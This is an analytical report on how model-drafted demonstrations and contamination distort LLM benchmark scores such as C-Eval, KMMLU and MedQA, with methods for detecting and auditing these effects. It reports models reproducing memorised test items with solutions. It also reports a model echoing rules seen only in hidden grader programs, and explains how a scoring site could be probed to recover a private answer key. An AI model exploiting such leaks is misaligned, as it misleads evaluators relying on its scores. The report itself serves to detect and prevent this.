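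While developing Medprompt, a set of prompting methods tested on medical exams, Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4's own rationales with ones that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. With five fixed demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 86.9% on four-option MedQA with its own rationales and 83.8% with the experts'. This 39-question difference is unlikely to be luck. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's rationales may suit its particular strengths and limitations, or that the experts' rationales may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question.

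Other explanations are possible. GPT-4's rationales were longer and broke the reasoning into smaller steps, and Nori and colleagues had discarded any that ended in the wrong answer. The experts' rationales could be very brief. The one for the runner with stuck ribs, for instance, just names the only muscle that starts at the right place. Zhao and colleagues print the same explanation with a different opening phrase, so the two studies share at least some human-written material and aren't independent. Another human explanation that Zhao and colleagues print, for MedMCQA, gives only the answer and a textbook reference.

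Neither comparison can separate the effects of quality, length and familiarity, because changing the author changed all three. The Medprompt comparison also used only one model. If GPT-4's rationales are better than the experts', they should help other companies' models too, and so give GPT-4 no advantage over those models.

Zhao and colleagues did test other models, and their results suggest that this is mostly what happened with GPT-3.5. When they replaced the human explanations with GPT-3.5's, Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points on MedQA, Phi3-mini 4.4 and Llama2-13B 3.0, all more than GPT-3.5 itself gained. But the weakest model, Llama2-7B, lost 9.2 points.

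In their main experiment, which included C-Eval, Li and colleagues had each model write complete demonstrations, including the questions, to suit each test question. On C-Eval with rationales, GPT-4 scored 67.8% with its own demonstrations and 67.0% with supplied ones, while GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% and 53.1%. These small gains may come from tailoring the demonstrations to each question rather than from the model's own style. Li and colleagues describe the supplied demonstrations as hand-crafted, but if they used C-Eval's published rationales, GPT-4 had drafted those as well.

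There is some evidence that familiarity plays a part, at least for weaker models. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of training rather than prompting, found that models assign a higher probability to their own explanations than to expert-written ones. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked examples and found that a model's own demonstrations help most when the model is weak. Their explanation is that demonstrations work best when the model can easily understand them. If that is right, the strongest models of late 2026 should gain little from their own style, because they can follow almost any clear solution.

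### When a model writes the whole test

Researchers have found larger effects when a model writes the test questions themselves. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models generate tests in maths and language understanding, then compared the results with those on human-made benchmarks. Since the tests differed in difficulty, they used relative scores:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of a group of reference models

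self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human-made test, where the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The seven models' self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

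Yuan and colleagues traced most of this to wrong answers in the key. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to repeat the mistake when it takes the test, and then gets a mark for it. When the researchers kept the human-made questions but used the model's answers as the key, the bias was 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in language understanding. When they kept the official key and only had the model rephrase the questions, it was 0.021 and 0.006. (The model's choice of topics accounted for a similarly small share.)

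C-Eval and KMMLU take both their test questions and their answer keys from real exams, so only the effect of style is relevant to them. When reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.021 is about 1.2 points and a bias of 0.006 about 0.4 points. Those figures are for a test in which the model had rephrased every question.

In translation, the effect was large enough to change rankings. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less common languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. Each model ranked first on average in the test it had written and graded, while Claude ranked last in the other two.

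Much of this bias came from the grading. The models favoured themselves by 0.26 to 0.55 places in a ranking of three when they also graded the translations, and by 0.09 to 0.24 places when an independent program did. The bias was close to zero when they wrote the texts in English. In the less common languages, each model's text was repetitive in its own way, and Xu and colleagues think each model handles its own kind of repetition best.

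The pattern was similar in a chat task that included Korean, the language of KMMLU. The average bias was about 0.06 places with Korean prompts and 0.07 with English ones, but 0.26 with Bemba. The models evidently know Korean well enough to avoid a bias as large as the one with Bemba.

The bias may disappear if the answer key is reliable. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) had a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model propose questions about whether a given software version meets a stated requirement. It discarded the models' answers and kept only questions on which two independent programs agreed. No model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did significantly worse. However, each model contributed only 60 questions, so the test couldn't have detected a small effect. The largest advantage, ten points for GPT-4.1, amounts to about six questions.

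Demonstrations should usually have less influence than test questions because the model doesn't have to solve them, and a strong model can often ignore them. But the same five demonstrations appear before every test question in a subject. If their style favours one model, it favours that model each time, so adding test questions won't average the effect out.

### What KMMLU's scores can tell

GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X both drafted rationales for KMMLU, and one of them seems to have an advantage in the scores. Son and colleagues tested four models with rationales on a hard subset of 4,104 questions, using GPT-4-Turbo in place of GPT-4 because it was cheaper to run.

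| Model | Full test, answers only | Hard subset, answers only | Hard subset, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 53.40% | 17.06% | 27.11% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | – | 30.52% | 25.28% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.47% | 21.10% | 20.70% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 47.28% | 22.59% | 18.18% |

HyperCLOVA X gained ten points and was the only model to improve in all four subject groups. GPT-4-Turbo, which is closely related to the other drafting model, lost five. These results would be consistent with a large advantage for the drafting model if HyperCLOVA X had written most of the published rationales.

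However, the way Son and colleagues chose the subset could produce a similar gain. They took questions that at least one of four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro, HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4) had answered wrongly. This lowers those models' scores with answers only, because the subset includes questions they are known to have failed. In an extreme case, a model guesses on 100 four-option questions and gets 75 wrong. If it takes those 75 again with the same prompt and settings, it will probably repeat its answers and score close to 0%. With any other prompt, it will guess again and score about 25%, even if the new prompt is no better.

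Three of the four models in the table scored below the 25% chance level with answers only, and HyperCLOVA X scored lowest. With rationales it scored 27.11%, only slightly above chance, so much of its gain may be recovery from an artificially low score.

GPT-3.5-Turbo also helped to choose the subset, yet its score hardly changed. The selection probably affected the two models differently, so this isn't strong evidence against the explanation. With answers only, HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 11 points on the full test but trailed it by four on the subset. The selection rule alone can't reverse their order, because it removes only the questions that all four models got right and so takes the same number of correct answers from each. Son and colleagues then took between 23 and 100 questions per subject, which may have changed the models' relative scores, or HyperCLOVA X may have answered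 differently in the second run. In either case, 17.06% is a poor baseline.

Another explanation, from Son and colleagues, is that models trained mainly on other languages struggle to explain specifically Korean matters. The results by subject give this some support. GPT-4-Turbo gained 2.3 points from rationales in science and mathematics and 6.6 in applied science, but its score in the humanities and social sciences fell from 33.37% to 19.68%. A score that far below chance also suggests, as with the weaker models on C-Eval, that some outputs contained no usable answer. HyperCLOVA X may simply be better at writing out its reasoning in Korean.

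The split of the rationales between the two drafting models is unpublished. If GPT-4 drafted most of them, HyperCLOVA X's gain would be evidence against an advantage for the model that drafted the demonstrations. Without the split, the scores are consistent with a large advantage, a small one or none.

### Swapping the demonstrations

A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter. Two models, A and B, each draft rationales for the same development questions, and a tester then runs both models with both sets. Suppose the scores are:

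| | A's demonstrations | B's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 80% |
| Model B | 78% | 79% |

Model A does two points better with its own demonstrations than with B's, and model B does one point better with its own. The mean advantage is 1.5 points:

((82 − 80) + (79 − 78)) / 2 = 1.5

Averaging the two advantages cancels out any general difference in quality between the demonstrations. If A's demonstrations are half a point better for every model, this adds half a point to A's apparent advantage and takes half a point off B's. That would explain why the advantages here are 2 and 1 rather than 1.5 each.

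A modest advantage can noticeably change a comparison. Model A leads by four points with its own demonstrations but by only one with B's. This three-point change is twice the mean advantage because switching demonstrations shifts the advantage from one model to the other. If B scored two points higher throughout, A would lead by two points with its own demonstrations and trail by one with B's.

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment with five models that are now old. These are the MedQA scores:

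| Model tested | Explanations by Llama2-7B | By Llama2-13B | By Mistral-7B | By Phi3-mini | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | **30.6%** | 30.2% | 25.1% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama2-13B | 32.2% | **35.5%** | 34.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.8% | 41.1% | **44.2%** | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| Phi3-mini | 49.1% | 55.3% | 54.4% | **57.1%** | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 57.1% | **57.5%** |

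Each row shows one model's scores, with the result for its own explanations in bold. Four of the five models did best with their own. The bold scores average 45.0% and the others 41.5%, an advantage of 3.5 points. But more than half of this comes from Llama2-7B, whose score fell below chance with explanations from Phi3-mini or GPT-3.5. Excluding Llama2-7B as both author and test-taker reduces the advantage to 1.6 points. There is no advantage between the two strongest models, GPT-3.5 and Phi3-mini. GPT-3.5 did 0.4 points better with its own explanations than with Phi3-mini's, but Phi3-mini did 0.6 points worse with its own than with GPT-3.5's.

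Zhao and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on 500 of Phi3-mini's explanations to make the two models' explanations more alike. Phi3-mini's score with Mistral's demonstrations then rose from 54.4% to 59.3%, which suggests that resemblance helps. But Phi3-mini scored only 57.1% with its own explanations, which should have worked best if resemblance were all that mattered, so the training must also have improved Mistral's explanations in some other way.

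Repeating the experiment with current models requires a test with many questions. In the maths experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 14% of a model's answers changed between right and wrong when the demonstrations changed. At that rate, the mean advantage would have a standard error of about 0.7 points on MedQA, so an advantage of 1.5 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. On C-Eval's 12,342 test questions, the standard error would be about 0.24 points, and the same advantage would be clear.

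These figures account only for chance differences in which questions are in the test. One set of drafts may also happen to be better than another, so each model should write several sets, under the same length limit and with the same check against the answer key. The tester should vary the order of the demonstrations, because Chung and colleagues found that order affected scores on reasoning tasks and that the effect grew with more examples. Testing both the raw and the corrected drafts would also help, because human revision may already remove any advantage.

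### Ways to reduce the advantage

The simplest precaution is to draft the demonstrations with a model that isn't being compared and isn't closely related to any model that is. This is difficult for a public benchmark, since most strong models come from a few companies that will all want their models included.

Using several drafting models divides the advantage among them. If A and B each write half the demonstrations in every subject, neither should gain much on the other, but both may still have a small advantage over a third company's model. Adding more drafters helps reduce that advantage. When Yuan and colleagues combined tests by several models, after correcting for other sources of bias, the average self-bias fell from 0.031 with three models to 0.008 with seven. A builder who uses several drafters should control what share of the demonstrations each one writes, which Son and colleagues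 apparently didn't, and should publish which model drafted each demonstration, so that anyone can check whether a model does better in subjects where it wrote more of them.

Human rewriting can remove a model's style, but only if it goes well beyond correcting errors, because a reviewer who changes one wrong figure leaves the rest of the wording as it was. Thorough rewriting could take about as long as writing from scratch, which would cancel most of the saving from using a model. A second model could do the rewriting more cheaply, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may introduce its own bias.

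Alternatively, every model could write its own rationales for the same development questions, so that all have the same kind of advantage. But a weak model may write poor rationales. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the less capable versions of GPT-3.5 did worse with their own demonstrations than with supplied ones. The scores would also depend partly on how well each model writes examples, which an exam isn't supposed to measure.

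For instruction-tuned models, the simplest remedy is to report zero-shot scores, since the prompts contain no demonstrations. Base models often need examples, so a benchmark builder can use demonstrations that give only the official answers, which contain no model-written text. A builder who still wants to publish scores with rationales can report zero-shot scores alongside them. If the drafting model leads its rivals by much more with rationales than without them, some of that lead may come from having written the examples.

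## How demonstrations can give away test answers

A demonstration can also raise scores by containing the answer to a test question. This can help every model that receives the prompt, unlike the drafter advantage, which comes from style. Making demonstrations can also leak information, for example when a builder types exam questions into a commercial chatbot, and published demonstrations can end up in training data. Leaks through the prompt are usually small, but test questions in training data can distort scores badly.

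### Repeated questions

Exam boards reuse questions, so a development question can have a near-copy in the test split. Son and colleagues removed many repeats, but not all, when they built KMMLU. Hong and colleagues later compared its questions by the longest sequence of text they had in common, and found 5.36% duplication within the test set and 5.46% overlap between the training and test sets. Actuarial exams also repeat questions. Chen and colleagues discarded about 35% of their raw questions as duplicates or near-duplicates when they built INS-ActBench.

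Nobody has published a count of how many of KMMLU's 225 demonstrations also appear in the test set, but a rough estimate is between two and twelve. The estimate is twelve if the demonstrations resemble the test questions, since about 5.36% of them would then have a copy in the test set. It is about two if they resemble the training questions, since roughly 1,900 test questions overlap with a training set of 208,522. A copy matters only if it is in the same subject as the demonstration, because the model is given only demonstrations from the subject being tested.

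A demonstration that nearly copies a test question doesn't always give away the answer. In C-Eval's chemistry demonstration, an acid of pH 2 and an alkali of pH 13 must be mixed in a ratio of 9:1. If a test question changed the alkali to pH 12, the ratio would be 9:11, so the demonstration would show the method but not the answer. If an exam board changed "which statement is true" to "which statement is false", a model that copied the old answer would get the new question wrong.

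### Facts in the rationales

The rationale in a demonstration can give away the answer to a test question, even if that question looks nothing like the one in the demonstration. Suppose a demonstration asks whether the unit of force is the joule, newton, watt or pascal. A thorough rationale would add that the joule is the unit of energy, the watt of power and the pascal of pressure, and a physics exam could easily include a question about any of these.

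Reviewers face a conflict because a rationale that explains why every wrong option is wrong also contains more facts that could help answer test questions. KMMLU's procedure raised this risk by favouring long drafts and using search results to write some of them. A draft that quotes a whole section of the building code is more likely to answer a test question than one that quotes only the relevant limit. Reviewers can reduce the risk by cutting facts that the explanation doesn't need.

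### How much the prompt can give away

If each of KMMLU's 225 demonstrations gave away one of its 35,030 test questions, the overall score could rise by at most 0.64 points. The limit is higher for smaller tests:

| Test | Test questions | Questions given away | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU, all subjects | 35,030 | 225 | 0.64 points |
| C-Eval, all subjects | 12,342 | 260 | 2.1 points |
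| KMMLU's hard subset | 4,104 | 225 | 5.5 points |
| A KMMLU subject of the minimum size | 100 | 5 | 5 points |
| Smallest subject in the hard subset | 23 | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Smallest subject in the hard subset | 23 | 5 | 22 points |

These limits assume that the model would otherwise get all the leaked questions wrong. A model that scores 60% without help would already get about 60% of them right, so it would gain about 0.26 points on the full KMMLU. A model that scores 80% would gain 0.13. Such leaks therefore slightly narrow the gap between strong and weak models.

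Repeated questions probably have much less effect than the maximum in the table. Twelve of them could add at most 0.03 points to the full KMMLU score. The effect of facts in rationales is harder to limit because one rationale can answer several test questions. If each rationale gave away three answers, the score could rise by at most 1.9 points. Neither is likely to change the overall ranking, but a builder who reports results for a single subject should check that subject's five demonstrations carefully.

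Some test questions give away their own answers even without demonstrations. Hong and colleagues found 42 of these in KMMLU by searching for the correct option in the question text. The models they tested did much better on these questions than on clean ones, but the 42 questions add at most 0.12 points to the full score.

Despite KMMLU's duplicates and faulty questions, models rank almost identically on it and on the cleaned-up KMMLU-Redux, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This suggests that the faults have little effect on the rankings. It is weaker evidence about the effect of memorisation, because Redux takes its questions from KMMLU, so a model that had memorised KMMLU would have an advantage on both.

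### Patterns in the answer letters

The letters of the correct answers in the demonstrations may influence how a model guesses. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt whose five demonstrations have the answers D, D, C, C and D. A model that picked up this pattern might choose D when unsure. In this case, the model correctly answered B.

A preference for D helps only if D is correct unusually often in the test. Suppose D is the answer to 30% of the questions instead of 25%, and a model guesses on 40% of them. Always guessing D would then add two percentage points to its score (0.4 × 5). Unlike a repeated question, a pattern in the letters can affect every guess, so the number of demonstrations doesn't limit the gain.

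A tester can check for this by shuffling the options in the test questions and running the test again. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the original letters were raising the score. Builders can prevent the problem by shuffling the options when they build the test, as Chen and colleagues did. With five demonstrations and four letters, they can also use each letter at least once and vary which one appears twice.

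### Leaks during drafting

A drafting model with web search may copy test answers into a demonstration. Exam websites often put many questions on one page, so when the model copies a published solution to a development question, it may also pick up the answers to neighbouring questions, some of which may be in the test split. Copying only the development question's solution does not leak test answers, because the answers to development questions are public anyway. A builder can guard against leaks by saving the pages that the search returned and comparing the drafts with them.

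Typing questions into a commercial chat service creates a different risk, because the company may keep the conversation and train future models on it, depending on the service's terms and the user's settings. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the KMMLU questions that Son and colleagues typed into ChatGPT, but it would be very hard for outsiders to find out.

Drafting exposed far fewer KMMLU questions than other work did. Son and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo paraphrase 2,000 test questions for a contamination check, and Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entire test set. Anyone who tests a commercial model also has to send it the test questions. For a benchmark with a private answer key, it matters most whether the answers are sent too. C-Eval's drafting prompts included correct answers, but only for the public development questions. Using the same prompts to write reference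 solutions for the test split would disclose the private answers.

### Published solutions in training data

The demonstrations for C-Eval and KMMLU are public, so later models may train on them. A model trained on them learns the benchmark's format, such as the fixed phrase before the answer letter, and the content of a few hundred solved questions. It learns test answers only where a demonstration overlaps with a test question. Knowing the format can still help a base model in a zero-shot test, where it might otherwise fail to give a usable answer.

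The effects are much larger when the test questions and their solutions enter the training data too. Qin and colleagues looked for such leakage in four public base models released by Chinese companies. They gave each model a few-shot prompt from one of 20 benchmarks, let it continue writing after it had answered, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options or other accompanying text, and the official answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization.

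| Base model | MMLU questions leaked | GSM8K questions leaked | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | under 0.1% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 6.9% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

After answering a school maths problem from GSM8K, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next problems in the test set, in order and with worked solutions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it reproduced 96.3% of the problems with their official solutions. One reproduction kept the original misspelling "examble". Published solutions, including their reasoning, can therefore enter training data in full.

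The last column in the table counts every leaked question as wrong, which moves ERNIE from first place to last. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. This overstates the effect of memorisation, because the model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway, so the adjusted score is best read as a lower limit. The published figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K questions right and 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the figures are 99% and 97%. Either the model is good at these questions, or it had also memorised many that it didn't write out.

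Leak rates for the exam benchmarks were mostly lower. They ranged from 0.9% to 3.8% for the English part of AGIEval and reached at most 0.4% for MMLU-Pro. GPQA was an exception, with ERNIE reproducing 34.6% of the questions. Qin and colleagues point out that finding no leaked questions doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

The method can also raise false alarms on benchmarks that contain nearly identical items. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of it, probably because a model that has one sentence in its prompt can work out the other. Exam questions that differ only in a number could cause the same problem.

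### Searching for shared text

The simplest way to look for leakage is to search for word sequences that two texts share. This works for comparing test questions with demonstrations, or with training data if the data are available. Hong and colleagues compared KMMLU with the Korean part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text for training models, and flagged 1.88% of the benchmark.

When a model's training data are secret, a web search can help identify the test questions it most likely saw. Chen and colleagues searched Google for three distinctive 13-word passages from each question in a sample of their actuarial questions. They counted a question as highly exposed if an official page or PDF containing it appeared in the top ten results. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the highly exposed questions and 91.3% on the rest, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the highly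 exposed ones. Only about 34 questions, or 6.88% of the sample, were highly exposed, so one answer changes a model's score on them by about three points.

Finding an overlap doesn't prove that it raised the score. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that 39% of the questions in a law school admission test overlapped with GPT-4's training data. Yet without images, the model's estimated score was higher on the questions that didn't overlap (167) than on the whole test (161), possibly because those questions were easier.

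According to earlier work reviewed in *LogitTrace* (2025), the more serious weakness of word matching is that it misses paraphrases and translations, which can raise accuracy without any word-for-word overlap. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that closely related material can point a model to the answer even after developers have removed every exact copy.

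Similarity search catches more of these cases. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the texts whose numbers are closest. It also returns many harmless pairs on the same topic, so a person has to read the results. This is manageable for demonstrations. Checking each of KMMLU's 225 demonstrations against its three closest test questions means reading 675 pairs, which takes about 11 hours at a minute each.

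The search should cover the rationales as well as the questions, because a fact in a rationale may answer a test question on a different topic. For each test question, a builder could also have a strong model check whether any of the subject's five rationales states the answer, and have people read the cases it flags.

### Testing what a model remembers

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word), and perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the words that actually follow:

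perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each successive word. If every probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model that has memorised a question should give the original wording a lower perplexity than a paraphrase.

Son and colleagues used this method to test eight open models on 2,000 KMMLU test questions, each of which GPT-4-Turbo paraphrased twice. All eight models had lower perplexity on the paraphrases than on the originals. Llama-2-70B's perplexity fell from 3.07 to 2.59, and Qwen-72B's fell from 10.75 to 7.23. Son and colleagues took this as a sign that the models weren't familiar with the original questions.

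This is weak evidence, because a language model's paraphrase is probably more predictable than the terse wording of an exam. Perplexity could fall even if the model had trained on the original. An average over 2,000 questions can also hide a few dozen that the model has memorised. A better check would include exam questions too new for the model to have trained on, paraphrased in the same way. If perplexity fell clearly less for the benchmark questions than for the new ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

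Word probabilities weren't available for GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, so Son and colleagues cut questions off partway and checked whether the models continued them with the original words. They scored how closely the next three or five words or word parts matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. When three were compared, GPT-4 averaged 0.004 and HyperCLOVA X 0.014. But HyperCLOVA X scored above 0.4 in 69 cases and GPT-4 in 21. GPT-4's high scores seemed to come from repeating words already in the prompt, whereas HyperCLOVA X sometimes produced wording that wasn't in the prompt.

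One of these completions is about the clear space required next to a turning device in a mechanical car park, and another is about how much concrete must cover a steel column for fire resistance. Son and colleagues suggest that HyperCLOVA X's training data included web pages that reproduced parts of the exams. The wording may also have come from the building regulations themselves, in which case the completions would show knowledge of the rules, which is what the exam is meant to test.

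Chen and colleagues tried another version of this test, in which three models saw only the question and had to reconstruct the answer options. Scores ranged from 27 to 38 out of 100 and were at most 5.5 points higher for questions that were easy to find online. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation, and a model can score above zero without it by solving the problem and producing the correct option.

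### Comparing older and newer questions

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data were collected. Testers who know only that date can therefore check for memorisation by comparing the model's scores on older and newer questions. Zhong and colleagues did this for GPT-4 with AGIEval's questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the 2022 exams were new to it.

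| Subject | All questions | 2022 questions | Number of 2022 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 76.9% | 73.0% | 37 |
| Biology | 75.7% | 77.6% | 58 |
| Chemistry | 51.7% | 42.2% | 64 |
| Physics | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the drop as minor, but in chemistry it was 9.5 points. This figure understates the difference between old and new questions because it compares the score on new questions with the score on all questions, including the new ones. GPT-4 got about 56% of the older chemistry questions right and 42% of the new ones, a difference of almost 14 points. With so few questions, the standard error of this difference is about seven points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

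Across the four subjects combined, GPT-4 answered 107 of the 179 new questions correctly. Its accuracy on the older questions in each subject would predict about 116, with a standard error of about seven questions. The data are compatible with no contamination and with an effect of ten percentage points or more.

The recent test by Chen and colleagues is more precise because about 480 of their questions came from exams held in May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on these than on the older questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. All the differences were under 1.5 points.

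Comparing by date can mislead because the newer exam may be harder or easier than the older ones and may contain old questions. Exam boards reuse material, so a tester should check the newer questions for near-copies in earlier papers before treating them as new.

### Ways to protect the test

C-Eval keeps its test answers private, so nobody can copy the official key from its files. But the questions are public, so anyone can have a strong model answer them and train another model on the results. The original exams may also still be online with their answers. In principle, a developer could also recover the key through the scoring website. If the website reports scores by subject, the developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up. An average subject has about 237 test questions, so one more correct answer raises its accuracy by about 0.4 points. Limiting the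 number of submissions would make this impractical.

Huang and colleagues also chose sources that models were less likely to have trained on. They took questions from mock exams and small local exams rather than national ones, mostly from PDF and Word files, and got permission to use about 2,000 questions that weren't freely available. The Polish medical exams in *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) had similar protection by accident, because the Polish Supreme Medical Chamber published them in compressed files, with the answer letters in a separate file from the questions. Even so, doctors may have discussed the questions and answers online before the official release. File formats also offer less protection now that models can convert files into text. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for KMMLU-Pro.

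Hong and colleagues instead plan to replace the questions in KMMLU-Pro every year. Its 2,822 questions come from the latest official exams for 14 professions, and the team found no overlap with FineWeb2 or with KMMLU's training and validation questions. However, each year's set is protected only until developers start to train on it, and scores from different years may not be comparable because the exams vary in difficulty.

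A builder can also put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every benchmark file. Developers can then remove any document that contains it from their training data, and testers can check whether a model can complete the string. This works only if developers cooperate, and people who copy questions to another website often leave the marker out. Using one marker for the demonstrations and another for the test questions would help show which a model had trained on.

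| Protection | What it makes harder | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer key | Copying the official answers | Someone answers the public questions and trains on the results |
| Little-known sources | Accidental collection from the web | Test-takers discuss the questions online |
| New questions every year | Training on the test in advance | The exam board reuses old questions |
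| Marker strings | Accidental training on benchmark files | Copies circulate without the marker |

Keeping the questions private as well as the answers protects a benchmark better, but not completely. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only one, the presence of test questions in the training data. A model may still have trained on the questions' source documents, on reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on many questions built from the same template. It may also find the answers during the test if it has web access. Training on source documents isn't always a problem, though, because some exams, such as one on building regulations, are meant to test knowledge of those documents.

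Even material that the tested model never receives can leak. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, hidden programs check the model's work. Qin and colleagues found that on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in these programs, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When they prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden program checks, although the task doesn't mention any.

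None of these protections prevents a demonstration from giving away an answer in the prompt, so the builder has to compare the demonstrations with the test questions before publishing either. If a demonstration matches a test question, replacing the demonstration is better because the test set stays the same and the builder has only one new rationale to review.

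## Auditing the finished pipeline

A benchmark's builders can replace a faulty demonstration before publication, but an outsider, such as a hospital choosing a model or a researcher citing a ranking, has only the finished benchmark and what its builders wrote about it. To decide how far to trust the scores, the outsider can run an audit in six steps: obtain the records, re-solve a sample of questions without seeing the answer key, grade the rationales, check for leakage, rerun the benchmark with different demonstrations, and report the results.

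Auditors should solve a question before reading its rationale, because they can't solve it independently afterwards. Before the reruns, they should also remove any test questions that the demonstrations give away, so that every run uses the same questions.

### Obtaining the records

An auditor should ask the builder for:

- the drafting model and its exact version, since a name like "GPT-4" covers several models
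- the full drafting prompt, including any solved examples in it
- whether the prompt contained the official answer
- the tools the model used, such as web search, and the pages it retrieved
- every draft, including the rejected ones
- every edit and the reason for it
- the reviewers' qualifications in the subjects they reviewed
- their disagreements and how they settled them
- the time they spent on each draft
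- the release date of the demonstrations and of any later corrections

Review times and edits show whether the reviewers checked the drafts seriously. If a reviewer approved 40 drafts on tax law in 20 minutes and changed none, the approvals are weak evidence that the drafts are correct. The demonstrations' release date shows which models could have trained on them.

The builders of C-Eval and KMMLU published only part of this record. The entries for C-Eval follow the May 2023 version of its paper.

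| Record | C-Eval | KMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model and version | Partly reported: GPT-4, no version | Partly reported: GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, no versions |
| Full prompt | Partly reported: one prompt, without its five solved examples | Partly reported: the template, without the three examples for search queries |
| Whether the model saw the key | Reported: yes | Reported: the printed prompt leaves it out |
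| Tools | Not reported | Reported: web search |
| Every draft | Not reported, apart from one example | Not reported |
| Every edit | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reviewer qualifications | Partly reported: names, but not fields | Partly reported: the authors, but not their fields |
| Disagreements | Not reported | Partly reported: 87% initial agreement |
| Time spent | Not reported | Not reported |
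| Release date | Partly reported: date of the paper only | Partly reported: a six-month public trial, no dates |

Both teams released the finished demonstrations, which matter most to an outsider. Son and colleagues also published their test prompts, code and settings, so anyone can read all 225 rationales and repeat the few-shot test. Huang and colleagues published their evaluation code and named the person who prompted GPT-4 and the three who revised its drafts, so an auditor at least knows whom to ask.

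Some of the gaps are easy to fill, for example from the dated history of changes kept in the public repositories that host the files. But if nobody saved the drafts, they can't be recovered. Son and colleagues give exact versions for the GPT models they tested, but for drafting they mention only the ChatGPT website. OpenAI has since replaced the model there several times, so running the same prompt today would produce different drafts.

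### Re-solving questions without the key

Next, people who know the subjects solve a sample of questions and compare their answers with the key. The sample should include a random selection of test questions and the demonstration questions, since each demonstration appears before hundreds of test questions. For C-Eval, outsiders have to use the validation split in place of the test questions because the test answers are private.

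Since solvers make mistakes too, the auditor should count a mismatch as an error in the answer key only if a textbook, regulation or second expert confirms it. Suppose the auditor confirms two errors in 60 test questions. The estimated error rate is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 11.5%, which is too wide to be very useful. Ten errors in 300 questions give the same estimate with an interval of about 1.6% to 6%.

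A strong current model can re-solve a whole test set and flag answers that differ from the key for people to check. It shouldn't be the model that drafted the solutions or a closely related one, which might repeat the same mistakes. Even an unrelated model will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key, so people still need to solve a random sample of the questions themselves.

### Grading the rationales

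The graders need a definition of a defect before they start. C-Eval's explanation of the acid and alkali question, for instance, is correct but skips the algebra. One grader might call that a defect and another might not, so the defect rate would depend mostly on who did the grading. Two people should grade each rationale separately, and the auditor should plant some errors to see how many the graders catch.

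If a share *p* of all rationales is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no defects is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

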